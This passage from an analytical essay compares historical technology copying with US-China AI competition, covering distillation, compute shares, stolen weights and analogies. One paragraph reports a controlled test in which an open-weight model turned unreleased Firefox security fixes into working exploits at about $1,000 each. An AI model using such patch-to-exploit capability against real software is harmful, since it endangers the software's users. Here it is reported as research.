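An employee who changes companies can pass on some AI knowledge very quickly. DeepSeek needed experiments to find the right training settings for R1, but a former employee could state them in a sentence. R1's core team was also far smaller than the F-35's workforce of thousands of engineers, so each member presumably knows a much larger share of the whole project. Other skills, such as keeping thousands of chips running together for weeks, are probably more like the craft knowledge Collins found among laser builders.

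These moves matter more as companies publish less. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the model's size, 175 billion parameters, and listed the sources of its training data. In its 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI withheld the size, hardware, computing power, data and training method, citing competition and safety. It then hid most of o1's reasoning. According to Hindustan Times, OpenAI and Anthropic have since moved to close a loophole, found in August 2026, that let Chinese companies read their models' reasoning. IBM had also become more secretive once others were copying it.

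Some AI developers have become more secretive than others. Several Chinese companies still publish their model weights, and DeepSeek published much of its method for R1, so American laboratories can also learn from the companies following them.

### AI agents as engineers

A follower can now rent some engineering help from the leader, as Alibaba reportedly did with Claude. In their LessWrong post, tilmanr and Schaeffer list this separately from distillation.

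AI agents can already do some reverse engineering. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a controlled test of GLM 5.3, an open-weight Chinese model, on the Firefox browser. The model studied security fixes that had not yet reached users, worked out what flaws they repaired and built working attacks on six versions for about $1,000 each. The task suited an agent because it had a finished fix to examine, and an attack either works or fails.

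If agents become good enough, a follower may need less absorptive capacity of its own, because it can rent some of the skill it lacks. Faraday, the small model that learned to choose better experiments, is early evidence that this skill could include judgement. But the leader gets its best agents first and may decide not to sell access to them. Agents that propose more experiments also need more chips to run them, so they may ease a shortage of engineers but worsen a shortage of chips, and chips are what Chinese companies lack most.

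### Compute as the scarce input

Early nuclear programmes depended on fissile material, and Soviet computer designers depended on the chips their factories could make. Compute limits AI in much the same way. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) estimates the world's AI compute at the equivalent of 17.1 million Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip. That compute has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. One Taiwanese company makes most of the chips in American data centres.

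The research group Epoch AI used customs records to work out where chips have gone since 2022, and its *Geopolitics of AI* estimates the American and Chinese shares. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026) gives more detail from the same research. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* covers which companies own the chips. *China’s share of global computing capacity likely to reach 30% by 2030* (Li, 2026) quotes a much higher Chinese figure from Wu Hequan of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, but he was speaking of computing capacity in general, so his figure cannot be compared directly with Epoch's.

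| What the estimate counts | United States | China | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI compute acquired since 2022 | 72% | about 10% | Epoch AI |
| AI compute acquired in the first half of 2026 | 78% | not given separately | 何 |
| Number of AI chips | not given | about 18% | 何 |
| AI compute owned by companies, end of 2025 | not given | just over 5% | Epoch AI |
| Computing capacity in general | 46% | 21% | Li |

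China has 18 per cent of the chips but only 10 per cent of the compute, so the average AI chip there is about half as powerful as the average chip elsewhere. The 5 per cent ownership figure leaves out smuggled chips. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, and its median estimate is about a third of the country's total. Counting smuggled chips would raise China's ownership share to about 7.5 per cent.

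Chinese companies also rent chips in other countries, mainly in South-East Asia. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that rented chips make up about a fifth of their compute, and a third of the compute suitable for training the most advanced models. ChinaTalk calls its numbers illustrative. The American rule of November 2026 requires a licence to supply chips to overseas data centres that give a Chinese company more than roughly 760 H100s' worth of compute. In ChinaTalk's model, each 10 per cent of the rented supply that the rule actually stops would delay China by a little more than a month by the end of 2028, so stopping half would delay it by about six months. How much the rule will stop is uncertain, partly because it exempts recommendation systems and because some chips already reach Chinese firms through intermediaries.

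Domestic chips are unlikely to fill the gap soon. Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce roughly 4 per cent as much compute as Nvidia in 2026, because its chips are less powerful and it makes fewer of them, according to *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026). Epoch thinks Huawei's compute output could fall to about 1 per cent of Nvidia's by 2028 if Huawei cannot buy foreign memory chips.

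China is much further behind the United States in compute than in what its models can do. Its best models trail by about half a year. According to Bogaart and colleagues, the world's new AI capacity is doubling every nine months. If the United States has about seven times as much compute as China, as Epoch's figures for each country's share imply, and both grow at that pace, China will need about 26 months to reach the present American level. 80,000 Hours puts the ratio at roughly 16, which would lengthen the gap to three years.

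Following the leader explains some of this difference. Two other reasons are that much American compute serves customers instead of training new models and that each further improvement takes several times more compute than the last. Individual companies may still face gaps as wide as the national one. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined.

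Compute is also a less strict limit than fissile material was. A bomb needs a minimum amount of plutonium, but a company short of chips can still train a weaker model. It can reuse its chips for the next model and rent more abroad if governments allow it.

### A trained model is a file

Model weights are unusual in that a copy is identical to the original and works as soon as someone loads it onto suitable hardware. The diagram that Fuchs passed to Moscow, by contrast, was only a start on building a bomb. The weights also take up little space. Kimi K3, which Moonshot has published, has 2.8 trillion parameters, and at one byte each they would fit on a single 2.8-terabyte hard drive.

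Running the model still takes chips. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so it would take 35 of them just to hold K3's parameters, and far more to serve millions of people. ChinaTalk points out that distilled and stolen models also need compute to deploy at scale.

DeepSeek released R1's weights in January 2025, yet Hugging Face and other groups spent months trying to reconstruct the data and training behind the model, because nobody can read the training method from the weights. A company that obtained a rival's weights could likewise use the model at once but might learn little about how to train the next one.

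The holder could still build on the file by fine-tuning the model or distilling smaller ones from its full output probabilities. It would also have skipped pretraining, which cost DeepSeek far more than the later work that turned V3 into R1. Unlike a captured B-29, a model that is good at programming could help build its successor. How much it would help depends on how capable it is and how many chips the holder has. Meanwhile the leader would be training its next model, and the holder would have to learn to train its own or obtain another file.

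### Chasing a moving leader

IBM kept ahead of the Soviet bloc partly by releasing a new range of computers every few years. China's stealth programme suggests that a design can be hard to match even when it changes little. The F-22 stayed much the same, but China still needed decades to make a suitable engine.

AI companies replace their best models within months. Hindustan Times compares Chinese companies to a water-skier, who may briefly go faster than the boat but never overtakes it. The comparison fits the Soviet bloc's computers better than it fits Amdahl and Fujitsu, which followed IBM's architecture but used some types of chip before IBM did.

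The comparison matters because some Americans want their own companies to slow down, and others fear that China would then take the lead. In their LessWrong post, tilmanr and Schaeffer argue that China's current lag is a poor guide to what would happen, because some Chinese progress comes from American chips and models and would slow too. ChinaTalk gives an example in which learning from American models saves Chinese companies six months. If American companies held back each new model for an extra six months, Chinese companies would lose about six months of new models to learn from, and the gap might hardly change.

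Soviet computer designers waited for IBM to add features before adding their own. But China kept working on its WS-15 engine after the Americans stopped making the F-22, and eventually built it. Which case is the better guide to AI depends on how much Chinese companies can do without American work, and estimates of that are still informed guesses.

### When success is cheap to check

Tupolev's team could weigh and test a Soviet part beside the American one within hours. A chipmaker has to run thousands of wafers to find out whether a lithography machine is reliable, and an engine maker needs hundreds of flying hours to find out the same about an engine. Even when faults are easy to test for, they can be hard to fix, as Soviet programmers found with IBM's operating systems.

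Cheap tests are more useful in AI than in earlier technologies, because reinforcement learning uses the results to train the model. American companies now use more than half of their computing resources for reinforcement learning and related methods, up from a twentieth in early 2024, according to Hindustan Times. Skills that can be checked automatically, such as competition mathematics and much programming, should therefore spread fastest between companies, and R1's results are consistent with this.

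Many useful abilities have no such check. It can take weeks to find out whether a model planned a long project well, and the people who rated early copies of ChatGPT often missed the copies' mistakes. A follower may therefore match the leader's test scores and still be worse at work that customers pay for. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI companies earn about 10 per cent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined AI revenue. This is weak evidence of a gap in quality, because most of the Chinese companies give their best models away.

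### How much can seven cases show?

Policymakers often reason from past cases, and this can go badly. *Analogies at War* (1992), by the political scientist Yuen Foong Khong, examines how American officials decided to send troops to Vietnam in 1965. Many compared Vietnam with Korea, which affected what they thought was at stake and whether they expected to win. Khong found that people tend to choose analogies for their surface resemblance and to keep them when someone points out the differences. George Ball, a senior State Department official, explained at length why Vietnam was not Korea, but did not persuade his colleagues.

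Richard Neustadt and Ernest May, who taught officials at Harvard how to use history, advised in *Thinking in Time* (1986) writing down how a past case resembles the present one and how it differs before drawing a lesson from it. They discuss an outbreak of swine flu at an American army base in 1976, which reminded officials of the deadly pandemic of 1918. The government vaccinated some 40 million people against an epidemic that never came.

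A Reuters headline called the Shenzhen EUV project a "Manhattan Project". Both projects were secret, important to the state and spread across many organisations. But the Manhattan Project's scientists did not know whether a bomb would work, while the engineers in Shenzhen know that EUV lithography works. They are closer to Khariton's Soviet team, which was copying a bomb that the United States had already exploded.

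The seven cases also have limited variety. The Soviet Union is a copier in three, and Chinese organisations are copiers in the other four. The United States tried to restrict what both could buy, so it is hard to separate the difficulty of copying from the effect of the restrictions.

Historians and journalists have mostly written about copies that were remarkably fast, remarkably slow or politically important. The more ordinary products that Mansfield studied mostly fell in between. Companies and governments rarely publicise the attempts they abandon, so the record makes copying look easier than it was. If ten companies try to match a new model, four succeed in six months and the rest give up, the average lag among the successful copies is six months, but a company that tries has only a 40 per cent chance of succeeding.

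The standard of success also differs between cases. The Tu-4's two years end with its first flight, and R1's 130 days end with a set of test scores. But China would count as having caught up in EUV lithography only once its machines were working in factories.

The older cases are a limited guide to AI because most of them involved copying hardware rather than software. Every additional bomber needs new materials and brings new chances of error, but a company can copy a working program or model for almost nothing. Mainframes are the only historical case in which software was a large part of what the followers copied, and much of the followers' difficulty came from the hardware needed to run it.

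The two AI cases are also very recent. Judged by speed alone, the Soviet bloc's computers seemed to be catching up with IBM's in the late 1970s, but they fell further behind in the 1980s.
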